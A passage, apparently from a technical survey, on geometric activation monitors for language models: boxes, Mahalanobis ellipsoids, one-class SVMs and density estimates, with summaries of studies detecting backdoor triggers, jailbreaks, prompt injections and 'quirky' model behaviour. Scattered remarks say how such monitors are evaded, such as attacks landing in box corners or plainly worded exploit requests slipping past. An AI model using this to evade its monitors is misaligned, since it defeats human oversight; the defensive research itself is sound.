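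Using several boxes weakens the guarantee because each box has fewer examples. If a builder divides 200,000 examples equally among ten groups fixed in advance, each box has 20,000 examples, and the bound for 4,096 coordinates rises from 4% to 41%. Yahiaoui and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the image experiments. More groups improved detection for a classifier with ten classes but slightly worsened it on similar images for one with 100 classes, which had fewer examples of each class.

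The bound applies to the average error rate over all the sets of examples the builder might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a higher error rate. The bound also fails when the traffic changes, and it limits only errors on the enclosed class.

### The empty space inside a box

A box does not account for correlation, so it accepts points like B in the cigar example. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the box runs from −3 to 3 on both. The point (2, −2) is well inside the box.

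The Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlation between coordinates. For two standardized coordinates x and y with correlation r, its square is (x² − 2rxy + y²)/(1 − r²). With r = 0.9, the squared distance at (2, −2) is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80, so the distance is about 8.9 standard deviations, compared with about 2.1 at (2, 2). If benign activations are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), only about four in a billion billion are at least as far from the mean as (2, −2) by this measure, yet the box accepts that point.

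Removing the correlation doesn't remove the extra space in the box's corners. If the cloud is round, a ball describes it well, and the ball fills less of the box around it as the number of dimensions grows. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, while a ball fills 52% of the cube in three dimensions and 0.25% in ten. In 20 dimensions the share is π¹⁰/(10! × 2²⁰), or about 2.5 parts in 100 million, so nearly all of the box lies outside the ball.

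The empty volume causes misses only if dangerous activations land in it. An attack that shifts many coordinates moderately can land in a corner of the box with every coordinate still inside its interval, but one that shifts a single coordinate a long way will leave the box.

### Choosing better axes

A builder can deal with correlation by rotating the axes before drawing the box. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the examples vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. In the example with correlation 0.9, the new axes run along the two diagonals. The standard deviation is 1.38 along the length of the cloud and 0.32 across it. A box of three standard deviations each way extends only 0.95 from the centre across the cloud. The point (2, −2) lies 2.83 from the centre in that direction, so the detector flags it.

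The builder can also keep only the first few components. Reducing 4,096 coordinates to 20 lowers the bound on false positives from 4% to 0.02%, but the detector no longer detects changes in the other 4,076 directions. The bound holds only if the builder chooses the axes without using the examples that set the intervals, for instance by fitting the components to a separate half of the data. Rotating the axes does not solve the problem of the box's corners.

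SAE features can also serve as the axes. They are normally zero or positive, and most are zero at any moment, so almost all the lower limits are zero and can never trigger an alarm. In effect, the box flags any feature that fires more strongly than it ever did in benign use. This halves the bound to d/(n + 1), but d can be very large for an SAE. With 65,536 features and 200,000 benign examples, the bound is 33%. Watching only 50 features related to hacking would reduce it to 0.025%. However, if even one security tester in the benign data made an exploit-writing feature fire strongly, that feature's limit would rise for everyone, including attackers.

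An SAE may also lack the feature that the detector needs. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that an SAE learns its features from data, so it will have no feature for behaviour missing from that data. The paper instead takes the axes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The method applies to fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further after their original training. Subtracting the original model's weights from the new ones shows what the fine-tuning changed. In each layer, the method takes two weight matrices that write to the residual stream and finds the 20 directions in which each one's output changed most, for a total of 40 directions per layer.

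The detector built on these directions is an interval rule. It measures how closely each token's activation lines up with each direction, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the activation's length. It records the lowest and highest values in ordinary traffic, separately for the user's tokens and the model's, and flags a conversation if any token has a value outside the relevant range. These ranges form a box around benign use, with cosine similarities as coordinates.

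Zhong and Raghunathan tested the detector on models with backdoors, which drop their safety rules when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Across nine setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of completions with the trigger, at a false positive rate below 1%. An earlier version of the paper covered 13 models and reported only 44% for one of them, at a false positive rate of 1.2%. These figures are for the detector's first exposure to a trigger. After each flag, the method widens the interval to include the new value, so a second use of the trigger could go undetected unless the operator reviews flags before widening the interval.

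They also tested whether the detector could flag questions about content that developers had trained three models to forget or block. They measured false positive rates on ordinary chat conversations and on MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

| Model | Content the test questions asked about | Questions flagged | False positives, chat | False positives, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
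| Zephyr-RMU | hazardous biology | 36.21% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Circuit Breaker | harmful requests | 95.42% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

The biology questions are the closest of these tests to pathogen design, and the detector missed nearly two thirds of them. The chat figures may also understate false positives, because the researchers removed conversations about the forgotten content before setting the intervals and measuring false positives. For Zephyr-RMU, this excluded many of the harmless biology questions that a real service would receive.

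The measured false positive rates are much lower than the bound. The method skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions, each with separate intervals for the user's tokens and the model's. In the backdoor tests, these 2,320 intervals were set using about 45,000 conversations, which gives a bound of about 10%, but the measured rate was below 1%. This is probably because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside many intervals at once. The bound counts each of them separately, even though they cause only one false alarm.

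However, the false positive rate rises quickly as the intervals are tightened. When Zhong and Raghunathan ignored the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end of every interval for Zephyr-RMU, the rate rose from 0.94% to 8.54%.

The method depends on having a base model to subtract. With directions taken from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some backdoored models and close to chance for others. Backdoors are also unusually easy to detect because the fine-tuning that plants them leaves a mark in the weights. An attacker who asks an untampered model for an exploit may instead be using skills from its original training. Safety training might still supply useful directions, as suggested by the result for Circuit Breaker, a model trained to block harmful requests.

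### A comparison of shapes on text

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared balls, cubes and rectangles on a related problem. A chatbot that answers from a fixed collection of documents should decline questions the collection can't answer. The group tested ways of recognizing such questions in 16 subject areas, including COVID-19 vaccines, substance use, chess and law. Half of the questions in each area belonged to the subject and half came from elsewhere, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

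A separate embedding model turned each question into a vector of 768 coordinates, which the group reduced to a few principal components. The detector then placed a ball, a cube or a rectangle around each new question and used the majority label of the training questions inside as its answer. If the shape contained no training questions, the detector rejected the new question.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average number of dimensions |
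|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.909 | 7 |
| Cube | 0.902 | 6 |
| Rectangle | 0.880 | 4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.930 | 768 |
| Logistic regression | 0.951 | 140 |

This is only indirect evidence about box detectors. The shapes are search windows around the new question, whereas a box detector is one fixed boundary around a whole class. The windows also depend on labels from both classes. Finally, the vectors come from a text embedding model, so they don't show what a language model computes while carrying out an attack.

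The table also doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because each method used a different number of dimensions. The rectangle's score depended heavily on which components it used. The figures above come from the components with the most variation. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues instead chose the components that best separated the two classes, the ball and cube scored 0.901 and 0.900, but the rectangle fell to 0.824.

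The group also tested the methods on 201 messages related to a real attack on the vaccine chatbot by users of the forum 4chan. Logistic regression fell to 0.582, while the cube and rectangle both scored 0.766. This is weak evidence for the simple shapes, because an unrelated method got exactly the same score and the chatbot should have rejected most of the messages. The cube and rectangle probably rejected nearly everything, since the windows had shrunk so much in training that most test questions had no neighbours inside.

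## Ellipsoids and Mahalanobis distance

An ellipsoid leaves out the empty corners that even a rotated box includes. The usual way to build one is to measure each activation's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the enclosed class and set a threshold on that distance.

### From whitening to an ellipsoid

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance after whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the cloud equally wide in every direction. Suppose the enclosed class has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. To whiten an activation x, we first subtract μ, which moves the centre of the cloud to zero. Then we rotate the axes onto the principal components u₁, …, u_d. Along these directions the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances λ₁, …, λ_d. Finally, we divide each coordinate by its standard deviation:

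zᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − μ)/√λᵢ

Every zᵢ now has variance 1. The squared length of z is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D²(x) = z₁² + … + z_d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The two expressions agree because the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ has the same principal directions as Σ, with 1/λᵢ in place of λᵢ.

In whitened coordinates, the points at distance τ form a sphere. Undoing the whitening stretches this sphere by √λᵢ along each direction uᵢ and moves its centre to μ, which gives an ellipsoid with half-axes of length τ√λᵢ. Changing the units of a coordinate does not affect D, because whitening divides the units out, but taking the coordinate's logarithm does.

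The same distance appears in the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance Σ:

p(x) = exp(−D²(x)/2) / √((2π)^d det Σ)

The denominator is the same for every x, so a larger distance always means a lower density, and a Mahalanobis detector ranks activations exactly as the fitted Gaussian does. If the activations are Gaussian, the detector's ellipsoid is also the smallest region that contains the same share of them. But if they form two separate clusters, the Gaussian can fit them badly. Its mean may lie in the empty gap between the clusters, and an activation at the mean gets a distance of zero, the least suspicious score possible.

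### An example by hand

Take four benign activations with two coordinates each: (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). Their mean is (0, 0). Each coordinate has variance (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5, and the covariance is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. To invert a two-by-two covariance matrix, we swap the two variances, change the sign of the covariance and divide everything by the determinant, here 5 × 5 − 3 × 3 = 16. This gives:

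D²(x, y) = (5x² − 6xy + 5y²)/16

For the point (2, 2), D² is (20 − 24 + 20)/16 = 1, so the distance is 1. For (2, −2), D² is (20 + 24 + 20)/16 = 4, so the distance is 2. All four examples have D² = 2, so a detector with its threshold at √2, about 1.41, has a boundary that passes through them. It accepts (2, 2) and flags (2, −2).

This ellipse happens to be the smallest one that contains the four examples, but the Mahalanobis contour that just encloses a set of examples is generally not the minimum-volume ellipse. Suppose we add twelve more benign activations, six at (1, −1) and six at (−1, 1). They all lie inside the ellipse, so the minimum-volume ellipse doesn't change. But both variances fall to 2 and the covariance falls to 0, so the Mahalanobis contours become circles. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are now both at distance 2, and no threshold can separate them. The smallest circle that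 contains all 16 examples has an area of 31.4, compared with 25.1 for the minimum-volume ellipse.

A Mahalanobis detector takes its shape from the covariance of all the examples, so routine traffic near the centre can determine that shape. The minimum-volume ellipsoid depends only on the outermost examples, so a single attack mislabelled as benign can stretch it a long way. Among 100,000 examples, the same mislabelled attack usually has little effect on the covariance, unless its activation is extremely large.

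### Estimating the covariance

With two coordinates, four examples were enough to compute an inverse. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates per layer, so its covariance matrix has 4,096 × 4,097/2 free entries, or about 8.4 million. Once we subtract the mean, n examples vary in at most n − 1 directions. With 200 examples, at least 3,897 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero. The estimated matrix is then singular, meaning it has no inverse, and whitening would require dividing by zero.

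The problem remains when there are just enough examples to invert the matrix. The squared distances of the examples used for the fit average about 4,096 whenever the inverse exists, regardless of the number of examples. Fresh activations get larger distances because the fit underestimates the variance in some directions. For Gaussian data and 8,200 examples, their average squared distance is about twice as large. A builder who set the threshold using the fitted examples would flag nearly every fresh benign activation.

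Shrinkage reduces this error by mixing the estimated covariance matrix S with a sphere. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published the standard recipe in 2004:

Σ̂ = (1 − ρ)S + ρmI

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and m is the average of the variances in S. The examples themselves determine the mixing weight ρ:

ρ = min{1, [(1/n²) ∑ₖ ‖xₖxₖᵀ − S‖²] / ‖S − mI‖²}

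In this formula, xₖ is the k-th example minus the mean, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator estimates how noisy S is, and the denominator measures how far S is from a sphere. The formula gives more weight to the sphere when S is noisier.

For the four activations in the example, the numerator is 8 and the denominator is 18, so ρ is 0.44. The variance along the length of the cloud falls from 8 to 6.7, and the variance across it rises from 2 to 3.3. The distance to (2, −2) falls from 2 to 1.55, while the distance to (2, 2) rises from 1 to 1.10. If the original matrix is singular, each zero variance becomes ρm, so the adjusted matrix has an inverse. The drawback is that distances again depend on the choice of units, because a sphere in one set of units is an ellipsoid in another.

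A diagonal approximation keeps only the variances and treats every covariance as zero, which reduces the numbers needed to 4,096. Its ellipsoid has axes parallel to the coordinate axes. Like a box, it does not account for correlation, so in the example (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same distance, 1.26.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector that needs only 200 clean examples. At the last token of the prompt, the detector takes the change in the activation from each layer to the next and computes a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for that change. In Llama-3-8B, this reduces 4,096 coordinates to one score for each of the 32 layers. A second Mahalanobis distance combines the scores. Its covariance matrix has only 528 free entries, so 200 examples are enough to estimate it with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.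 To set the threshold, Min, Pham and Sun left out each example in turn, refitted the second covariance matrix on the other 199 and scored the one left out. This avoids much of the bias that comes from scoring the same examples used to fit the matrix.

The group tested the detector on backdoored models, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes. On two of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, fewer than 1% of backdoor attacks got past it on average. On the other two, the averages were 4.2% and 1.3%, but each excludes one backdoored model because it misbehaved even on clean inputs. Including those models raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%.

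The detector flagged 12% to 16% of clean inputs in the backdoor tests, far too many for a public service. It also seems to respond partly to how an attack is worded. When the group removed the jailbreak wording and kept the harmful requests, the detector flagged only 27% of them on Llama-3-8B, but 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. A plainly worded request for an exploit could easily get past a detector like this.

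### Covering a share of the data

Min and colleagues fixed the shape of their ellipsoid and then chose its size. Someone building a detector might prefer to search directly for the smallest region that contains, for example, 98% of the benign examples. If the region must contain all the examples, algorithms can find the smallest ball or ellipsoid in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Leaving some examples out makes the problem much harder, because the algorithm has to choose which ones, and there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to leave out 20 of 1,000.

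A problem with many possible choices can still be easy if a clever method avoids trying them all. Shenmaier proved in 2015 that this problem is hard, using graphs, which are networks of vertices joined by edges. Suppose every vertex has r edges. Turn each vertex into a point with one coordinate per edge, equal to 1 if the edge touches the vertex and 0 otherwise. Two neighbouring vertices share an edge, so the squared distance between their points is 2r − 2, while for any other pair it is 2r.

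A clique is a set of vertices that are all neighbours, so its points lie slightly closer together. The points of a clique of size k fit in a ball of squared radius (r − 1)(1 − 1/k). If the graph has no clique of that size, any ball containing k points has a squared radius at least 2/k² larger. An algorithm that found the smallest ball containing k points would therefore also determine whether the graph has a clique of size k. That problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in every case unless P = NP.

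Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, showed that even getting very close to the smallest radius is NP-hard for an algorithm that must output a ball. They avoid this barrier by outputting an ellipsoid. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For every pair of examples, draw a ball centred on one and reaching to the other. At least one of these balls contains every example in the unknown best ball and has at most twice its radius.
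2. In each candidate ball of radius R, find the directions in which the examples have a variance above about R²/√d. There can be at most about √d such directions. Shrink the space along each of them by a factor of √d.
3. In the shrunken space, find the smallest ball centred on the mean that covers the required share.
4. Undo the shrinking, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid, and keep the smallest ellipsoid found across all the candidates.

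Step 3 uses the mean because the true centre of the best ball can depend on a few outlying points, which makes it hard to find. Once no direction has too much variance, most examples are almost as close to the mean as to the true centre. A Mahalanobis detector uses the same idea, but rescales every direction and tries only one candidate.

The guarantee compares the ellipsoid, which must cover a share δ of the data, with the smallest ball that covers a slightly larger share, δ + γ. The ellipsoid's volume is at most about e^√d times the ball's, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors in the exponent. With 4,096 coordinates, this factor is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷, but it corresponds to an increase in radius of only 1.6% because the volume of a ball grows as the 4,096th power of its radius. Earlier algorithms had a factor of about e^(d/log d), which by the same rough calculation corresponds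 to 13%. Even 1.6% can matter, however, because distances from the mean vary so little in high dimensions.

For activations, the guarantee has bigger problems than the 1.6%. It needs on the order of d²/γ² samples, or about 1.7 billion for 4,096 coordinates and γ = 0.1. The number of candidate balls is the square of the number of samples, so the algorithm is impractical at this scale even though it runs in polynomial time. The best ball is also a weak standard for a cigar-shaped cloud, because it has to be as wide as the cigar is long.

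*Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the stronger comparison with the best ellipsoid. Statisticians have studied this problem since Peter Rousseeuw proposed the minimum-volume ellipsoid in 1985 as an estimate that outliers can't easily distort. If the ellipsoid may be arbitrarily thin, guaranteeing any approximation to the smallest volume is NP-hard. The paper therefore assumes a limit β on the ratio of the longest axis to the shortest.

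Their polynomial-time algorithm has a setting γ, between 0 and 1, that trades size against coverage. If the best ellipsoid leaves out a share α of the examples, theirs leaves out at most a constant times α/γ. Its volume is about that of the best ellipsoid stretched by a factor of (4β)^(2γ) in every direction. With β = 100 and γ = 0.1, the stretch is about 3.3, and the share left out can be as large as 10α times the constant. This is a theoretical advance, since no earlier polynomial-time algorithm had a guarantee of this kind, but it gives someone building a detector little reason to stop using the covariance.

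### Flat and curved boundaries between two classes

If the builder has examples of both classes, an activation can be scored by its squared distance from the benign mean μ_B minus its squared distance from the dangerous mean μ_D. When both distances use the same covariance matrix, the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears in each and cancels, which leaves:

f(x) = 2(μ_D − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + μ_Bᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_B − μ_Dᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_D

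This is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so the boundary is a plane. The detector has the same form as a logistic-regression probe, but its weights come from two means and a covariance matrix. Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis.

Suppose the benign mean is (0, 0), the dangerous mean is (4, 0), and both classes have the covariance matrix of the four activations in the worked example. The score is then 2.5x − 1.5y − 5. The second coordinate gets a negative weight even though both classes have the same mean on it. The two coordinates tend to rise together, so a high first coordinate is weaker evidence of the dangerous class when the second is also high. The point (3, 3) is closer to the dangerous mean in straight-line distance, but its score is −2, which puts it on the benign side.

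With separate covariance matrices, the squared terms no longer cancel, and the boundary is a quadratic surface such as an ellipsoid or a hyperboloid. This helps when the classes differ in spread. If both classes have the same mean but dangerous activations vary three times as widely, the flat score is zero everywhere, while the quadratic score flags activations far from the mean. The disadvantage is that the dangerous class, which usually has fewer examples, needs its own covariance matrix. Even with TrajGuard's 64 coordinates, each class's matrix has 2,080 free entries, and Liu and colleagues apply shrinkage.

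In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) use a shared covariance matrix to detect harmful prompts. At each layer, they average the last-token activations of safe prompts and of harmful prompts to get two prototypes. They invert the shared covariance with a stabilized estimate similar to shrinkage, measure a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to each prototype, and convert the two distances into a probability of harm. They then combine the probabilities from all layers using learned weights, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero so that the detector uses only the most informative layers.

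The group trained the method on WildGuardMix, a public collection of safe and harmful prompts, and tested it on eight datasets. They reported F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. The figures below are percentages averaged over the eight datasets.

| Model | Ordinary distance, last layer | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, several layers |
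|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 77.2 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.4 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| OLMo2 7B | 83.6 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

Both kinds of distance give a flat boundary at a single layer, so the gain of 6 to 10 points between the first two columns comes from tilting that boundary to account for the covariance. Logistic regression can also learn such a tilt, and the last-layer Mahalanobis classifier beat it by only 1.0 to 2.6 points on three models and trailed it by 0.1 on Mistral. WildGuard, the strongest separate moderation model in the comparison, averaged 88.9, and only the OLMo2 version of the prototype method scored higher.

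These averages understate the importance of false positives. Two of the eight datasets contain no benign prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would score perfectly on them. In another test, the group had the model refuse every prompt the detector flagged. On the Llama model, successful attacks fell from 36% to 16%, while refusals of benign prompts rose from 2.5% to 5.9%.

The choice of training examples also strongly affects performance on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On XSTest, a dataset built around such requests, the detector's F1 on the Llama model was 97.4 after training on WildGuardMix but 79.4 after training on Aegis, another dataset. For cyber misuse, the group's error analysis is encouraging, since no cyberattack prompt in WildGuardMix fooled the detector on all four models. But these prompts are requests for text, so they don't show how the method would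 perform on a long hacking session.

### Tests on quirky models

The prototype method needs labelled harmful prompts. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested whether a Mahalanobis detector could detect unusual behaviour when fitted only to normal examples. The group trained "quirky" language models, which answer questions differently depending on a name in the prompt. A model answers as accurately as it can when the name is from an "Alice" group, but follows an unreliable rule of thumb when the name is from a "Bob" group. The questions cover several subjects, including arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

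The detector computed its mean and covariance from easy questions with four of the Alice names. The test used hard questions with twelve other Alice names and twelve Bob names, and the detector had to give the Bob prompts higher scores. An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, which made detection easier on several datasets, probably because the detector could detect the name itself.

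On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.871 when it combined all the layers. It did much worse on three datasets (sentiment, science questions and a test of whether one sentence follows from another) and scored at least 0.988 on all the others. By accident, nearly all the easy questions in the science dataset had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even normal test prompts looked unfamiliar.

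Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later reported a lower average for Mistral, 0.816, and only 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. On Llama, the detector still reached an AUROC of 1.000 on both addition and multiplication when it combined the layers. On most other subjects, the detectors did little better than chance, in some cases because the model had never properly learned the quirk. But Llama did learn it for populations and sentiment, and the AUROC averaged across all the detectors was still only 0.494 and 0.528, respectively.

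The change from easy to hard questions also affects the scores. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population questions, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts, and the second separated easy normal questions from hard ones. Mahalanobis distance adds up departures along both directions, so a hard but normal question gets a higher score. Detection on Mistral was still good for this dataset.

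The group also tried a detector that uses the unlabelled test prompts. It whitens them with the covariance of the normal examples, then looks for directions in which the prompts vary more than expected. This raised the average AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The gain may be smaller in real traffic, where attacks are probably too rare to add much variance.

More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't help. A normalizing flow is a network trained to transform a complicated distribution into a simple one without losing information. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance applied to the flow's output had an average AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 on raw activations. The density computed by the flow did much worse, at 0.581. EleutherAI suspected this was because the flow had learned from the original Llama's activations, which differ from those of the quirky versions.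 With SAE features, a diagonal Mahalanobis distance scored 0.729, and counting the active features that had never fired on the normal examples scored 0.737.

These detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers, depending largely on the distance between the mean activations for Alice and Bob. Johnston and colleagues divided the square of this distance by the total variance of the activations. No detector performed well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's. Computing the ratio requires examples of the attack, so an operator can't check it in advance for an attack nobody has seen. EleutherAI found the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

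## Kernel, nearest-neighbour and density boundaries

Kernel, nearest-neighbour and density methods compare a new activation with stored examples, or with a model fitted to those examples, and their boundaries can take almost any shape. They can follow a crescent-shaped cloud or leave out the gap between two clusters, which an ellipsoid can't do because it is a single convex region.

### The one-class support vector machine

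Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, proposed the best known of these methods, the one-class support vector machine (SVM). It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2h²))

The similarity is 1 when two activations coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h controls how fast it falls. At a distance of h the similarity is 0.61, and at 3h it is 0.01.

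A kernel like this equals the dot product φ(x)·φ(y) of two vectors in another space, called the feature space (unrelated to SAE features). For the Gaussian kernel this space has infinitely many dimensions, but the method needs only the dot products, so it never computes φ. A flat boundary in feature space can correspond to a curved one in activation space.

The one-class SVM separates the n examples from the origin of the feature space with a plane, and puts that plane as far from the origin as it can:

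minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) ∑ᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vector w gives the plane's direction and ρ its offset. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the plane, and ν is a setting between 0 and 1. It makes sense to separate the examples from the origin because an activation far from every example has a dot product near zero with all of them, which puts it on the origin's side. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) point out in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* that a Gaussian kernel can always make this separation, since the dot products between examples are all positive.

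At the solution, w is a weighted sum of the φ(xᵢ). The weights αᵢ solve an equivalent problem:

minimise ½ ∑ᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and ∑ᵢ αᵢ = 1

The detector's score is then

f(x) = ρ − ∑ᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

and it flags x when f(x) is above zero, meaning that x is not similar enough to the stored examples. Many of the weights are usually zero. The examples with positive weights are the support vectors, and the detector has to store only those.

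The constraints also explain ν. Every example outside the boundary has the maximum weight, 1/(νn), and the weights add up to 1, so at most νn examples can be outside. Because no weight can exceed 1/(νn), at least νn examples must have positive weights. With 40,000 benign examples and ν = 0.01, the boundary leaves out at most 400 of them, and the detector stores at least 400. In a toy problem with ν = 0.1, Schölkopf and colleagues found 3% of the points outside and 24% among the support vectors. Both shares approach ν as the number of examples grows.

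Roth (2004), in *Outlier Detection with One-class Kernel Fisher Discriminants*, objects that a method that needs the expected share of outliers in advance can't really detect outliers. The objection is fair when the goal is to clean a dataset, but it matters less to an operator who can tolerate flagging 1% of benign traffic. However, ν limits only the share of training examples that fall outside the boundary, and new benign activations can fall outside more often. Schölkopf and colleagues proved a bound for new examples, but it applies to a slightly larger region than the one the method fits.

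### The smallest ball in feature space

Support vector data description (SVDD) starts from a different picture. It looks for the smallest ball around the examples, with centre a and radius R, and lets some examples stay outside at a price C:

minimise R² + C ∑ᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Without a kernel, SVDD gives an ordinary ball among the activations, while the one-class SVM gives a half-space. With a Gaussian kernel they give the same boundary. The centre is again a weighted sum of the φ(xᵢ), and its weights maximise

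∑ᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − ∑ᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and ∑ᵢ αᵢ = 1. An activation's similarity to itself is always 1, so the first sum is 1 whatever the weights are. Only the second sum matters, and with C = 1/(νn) this is the one-class SVM's problem. The squared distance from the centre is

‖φ(x) − a‖² = 1 − 2 ∑ᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + ‖a‖²

so x lies inside the ball exactly when its weighted similarity to the examples is high enough. Geometrically, a Gaussian kernel puts every φ(x) on a sphere of radius 1, and a ball and a plane can cut the same cap from that sphere.

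With n examples, the setting C is useful only between 1/n and 1, so for 40,000 examples the range is 0.000025 to 1. Chang, Lee and Lin proved in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* that the best radius is zero when C is below 1/n, in which case the detector flags everything that doesn't coincide with the centre. Users of their software had run into trouble with such values. Every C above 1 gives the same ball, the smallest one that contains all the examples.

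### How bandwidth breaks a region into islands

Suppose an activation has one coordinate and the builder has two benign examples, at 0 and 2. By symmetry each gets a weight of ½, and for any ν below 1 both lie on the boundary. The detector accepts an activation if its weighted similarity to the two examples is at least as high as the examples' own.

| Bandwidth h | Weighted similarity at 0 and at 2 | Weighted similarity at 1 | Accepted region |
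|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.803 | 0.882 | everything from 0 to 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.135 | two islands, each about 0.001 wide |

The region splits when h falls below about 0.91. At h = 0.5, the detector has in effect memorised its examples, and it flags a new benign activation at 1. Lowering the required similarity from 0.500 to 0.13 rejoins the parts, but the region then extends from −0.8 to 2.8.

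A builder can catch a bandwidth that is too narrow by holding back some benign examples and counting how many the detector flags. A bandwidth that is too wide is harder to notice, because held-back benign examples pass easily and only attacks would reveal that the boundary encloses too much space. According to *One-class Classification*, SVDD with a Gaussian kernel changes from a density estimate with a bump at each example to the original ball as the kernel widens. A very wide kernel therefore can't follow the data any better than the ball can.

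Bandwidth also affects whether a small group of examples influences the region. In a toy problem from Schölkopf and colleagues, a few points in a corner had almost no influence when ν was 0.5, but either a lower ν or a narrower kernel brought them in. For a monitor, such a group might be the few benign conversations in a rare language or a handful of attacks mislabelled as benign, and the method treats both the same way.

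### Estimating a density

The bumps in a kernel density estimate all have the same weight:

p̂(x) = (1/n) ∑ᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2h²)) / (2πh²)^(d/2)

The detector flags x when the estimated density p̂(x) is below a threshold. A one-class SVM becomes this detector as ν approaches 1, because the constraints then force every weight to 1/n. Since the weights are equal, the detector must store every example.

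Dimension is the larger problem. For smooth densities, the average squared error of the best kernel estimate from n examples in d dimensions shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)). Ignoring constants, matching the accuracy of 100 examples in one dimension takes about 400,000 examples in ten dimensions and 4 billion in 20. Nobody can estimate a density over 5,120 coordinates this way without strong assumptions about its shape. The SVM estimates only one region rather than the whole density, which is easier but still depends on the same similarities.

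Nearest-neighbour detectors score a new activation by its distance r to the k-th closest example labelled benign. With k = 1, the accepted region is a union of equal balls, one around each example, so a single attack mislabelled as benign makes the detector accept other attacks near it. With k = 10, this takes about ten mislabelled attacks close together. The score also gives a density estimate. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has a volume proportional to r^d and contains k of the n examples, so the density there is roughly k/n divided by that volume. The ball is small where examples are dense and large where they are sparse, though in high dimensions the nearest and farthest examples can be almost equally far away.

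A Gaussian mixture needs fewer examples because it assumes more. It describes the enclosed class as several overlapping ellipsoidal clouds:

p(x) = ∑ⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

Here N is the Gaussian density, and component j has weight πⱼ, mean μⱼ and covariance matrix Σⱼ. Nobody knows which cloud produced which example, so the standard fitting method, expectation-maximisation, guesses and corrects in turns. The expectation step computes each component's share of the responsibility for each example:

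rᵢⱼ = πⱼ N(xᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ) / ∑ₗ πₗ N(xᵢ; μₗ, Σₗ)

The maximisation step then recomputes every weight, mean and covariance matrix, counting each example in proportion to its responsibility.

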